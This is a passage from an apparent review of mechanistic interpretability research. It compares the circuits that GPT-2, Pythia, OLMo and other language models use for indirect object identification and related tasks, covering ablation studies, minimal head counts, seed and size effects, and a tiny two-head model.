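Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only on IOI. They first used path patching to find the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, which has three steps much like those in GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this on to name movers, and the name movers copy the other name.

They then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they selected the heads again. A head had to score above 10% on a test of its supposed function, and ablating it had to lower the logit difference. For each step, they calculated

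$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the selected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could act at that step}}$$

For example, the score for the second step compares the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers with the effect of all components before the name movers. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function.

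This is good evidence that the roles and the main connections between them persist, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is identical. A score of 50% leaves half of a step's effect to components that the account does not describe, and two models could have the same score while passing different information along the same route. The researchers did check that the S-inhibition heads' position information affected where the name movers attended. But Franco and colleagues later studied individual prompts and found that even the same name mover in GPT-2 small can respond to quite different signals.

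There were also differences between sizes. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads, while circuits in other Pythia models did.

More surprisingly, copy suppression heads play the same general role in GPT-2 small and Pythia but have opposite effects on the task. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", the right answer, whereas Pythia's heads help by lowering the score of "John". Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already strong predictions when Pythia's heads act, and the heads suppress the one that appears most often. GPT-2 medium also has a head that helps in this way, so the effect is not unique to the Pythia family.

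### Models that differ only in their random seed

Models of different sizes differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of the random seed, a study by He and colleagues used five models from Stanford's Mistral project, which have GPT-2 small's architecture and share one training recipe but started from different seeds. The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but that model was trained differently, so any differences between it and the other five can't be attributed to the seed alone.

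Their test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. In one, John gives Mary a drink, and in the other Mary gives John one. The researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the final token with their outputs from the second. The replacement succeeds if the model now prefers "John". The size of the circuit is then the smallest number of heads that succeeds on more than a given share of pairs:

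$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

Here $S$ is a set of heads, $\mu_S$ is its success rate and $\tau$ is the threshold.

This search was exact within its limits, whereas most searches for circuits are approximate. For each model, the researchers took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. At a 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them. No pair of heads was enough in GPT-2 small, and exactly one pair was enough in each of the other models.

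These counts are much smaller than the 26 heads in the published circuit because the test is narrower. It changes only the final token, so it misses the heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". It also counts heads that can switch the answer while the rest of the model keeps running, rather than heads that can do the task alone.

At a 95% threshold, the five seed models needed two or three heads, although all were about equally accurate. In one of them, the number rose from two to three and then fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

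As He and colleagues acknowledge, the difference between two and three heads may be small in practice. If the best pair's success rate falls from 95.1% to 94.9%, the count goes up by one. They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Suppose the best set is half a percentage point below the threshold. A researcher who tests every candidate on 100 prompts has a 38% chance of wrongly concluding that one of them passes. With 2,000 prompts, the chance is 16%. Tigges and colleagues used 70 IOI prompts, so sampling error may account for some of the fluctuation in their circuits' sizes.

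The exact counts show that accuracy does not determine how many heads carry the answer. Models with different counts could still use the same algorithm, since one model could divide a role between two heads.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* found a larger difference between seeds. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on short stories with a hidden code word that the model later had to recall. All six learned to do this, but with different heads. In one, ablating four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 82.6%. In another, ablating four heads in the last two layers reduced accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, and some first-layer heads also mattered. Heads in different layers are not interchangeable, so the seed affected which layers the model relied on, as well as which heads.

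### Heads that look right but may not matter

A quick way to look for a known circuit in a new model is to find heads with the expected attention patterns. Xu tried this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. For each type of head in the IOI circuit, Xu selected a small group of heads by attention pattern, mean-ablated them and measured how often the right name was still the top prediction.

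| Group ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Ablating a different group of heads did the most harm in each model. In Pythia, ablating the heads that looked like name movers slightly improved accuracy. Xu concludes that the three models solve IOI by different mechanisms, and that researchers should work out the circuit again for each new model.

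Part of this disagreement between models comes from using accuracy as the measure. All three models prefer the right name to the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. OLMoE's accuracy is low because it often predicts a word that isn't a name. When Xu ablated OLMoE's S-inhibition heads, accuracy hardly changed, but the average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models if we take the logit difference into account.

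Backup heads could explain another part, since they may take over from ablated heads in Pythia as they do in GPT-2 small. Ablating Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together reduced accuracy to 37.6%, about 20 points lower than ablating the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model scored the wrong name higher on average. Tigges and colleagues, who patched specific paths and measured the logit difference, found that name movers and copy suppression heads performed most of the final step across the Pythia models they tested.

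The difference in previous token heads is harder to explain away. Ablating these heads in Pythia ruined its performance on IOI but did not change its accuracy on greater-than, so the ablation had not simply broken the model. In OLMo and OLMoE, the same ablation did not reduce accuracy on IOI. The result for OLMo's name movers should still be read with some caution, because ablating random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

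The most convincing case against relying on attention patterns comes from another task, in which Pythia had to read where two people live and then complete "[name] lives in" for one of them. Xu selected the five heads that attended most clearly to the right city. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt and only secondarily to the city. Ablating each head separately also raised accuracy, so the result did not depend on one unusual head.

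On the greater-than task, ablating the five heads that attended most to the start year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points. The same test lowered OLMo's accuracy by less than one point, though it reduced the model's preference for valid years by about 2 logits.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar problem with induction heads. Ablating the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each model removed only 4.7% of the benefit of repeating a random sequence in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, but 63.7% in one of the smaller models tested. Because GPT-2 large has 720 heads, the work may be spread across many weaker ones. Attention patterns can help identify heads to test, but they don't establish how much each head contributes.

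### Solving the task with two heads

All the models so far learned IOI as a by-product of learning to predict text. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models only on IOI. Instead of full sentences, the models saw short sequences such as "John Mary John", followed by a marker at which they had to answer "Mary".

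A model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs got every sequence right. With only one head, the model attended to both names equally, so it gave each a probability of about 50%.

In the two-head model, the first head roughly adds the vectors for both names, and the second adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one. If $c$ is the vector for the right name and $w$ the vector for the wrong one, the sum is

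$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

The wrong name cancels out. The real outputs fit this only approximately, because the second head's output also overlaps with the sum of the two names.

In GPT-2 small, earlier heads steer the name movers away from "John" so that they mostly copy "Mary", whereas the tiny model copies both names and removes one. The tiny model could not use GPT-2 small's method, which requires one layer of heads to act on the output of another.

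Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed similarly and did combine information across layers. The preprint attributes this mainly to the second head's queries and values, while the version published in 2026 attributes it mainly to queries and keys.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be more complicated than a task requires because the same components have to serve many tasks. This is plausible, but the tiny model's task was also much easier. It had only six names, which always appeared in the same positions. Each training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so there were no new ones to test the model on, and its perfect score doesn't show that it learned a general rule. The result does show that correct answers on IOI are not enough to identify the algorithm, as the Clock and Pizza models showed for modular addition.

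### Larger models

In 2023, Tom Lieberum and others tested whether circuit analysis scales to a large model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, using multiple-choice questions. Xu cites their work as evidence that different models use different heads for the same task. But because they studied a different task from IOI or greater-than, their work cannot show whether either of those circuits recurs at that scale.

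He and colleagues applied their test to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, using IOI, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. There were too many combinations of heads to try them all, so they searched for promising sets. Before testing these sets on new prompts, they wrote down which threshold each should pass and how many trials it would take to confirm this. Of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, 220 passed.

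Proving that no smaller set would work took far more trials, because it meant ruling out each head alone or every pair of heads. The researchers established the exact minimum number of heads for six of 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needs two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions each need three. All three models are at least 99.9% accurate.

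By this measure, circuits do not grow steadily with model size, although Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models had larger circuits. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues count the few heads at the final token that can switch the answer, whereas Tigges and colleagues count all the heads and MLPs needed to reproduce most of the behaviour.

Neither count measures what the heads do. The best evidence that roles carry over to larger models still comes from work on Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters and the larger GPT-2 models, mostly on IOI. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The known types of head are therefore useful hypotheses about a new model, but researchers still have to find the heads and test how they work together.
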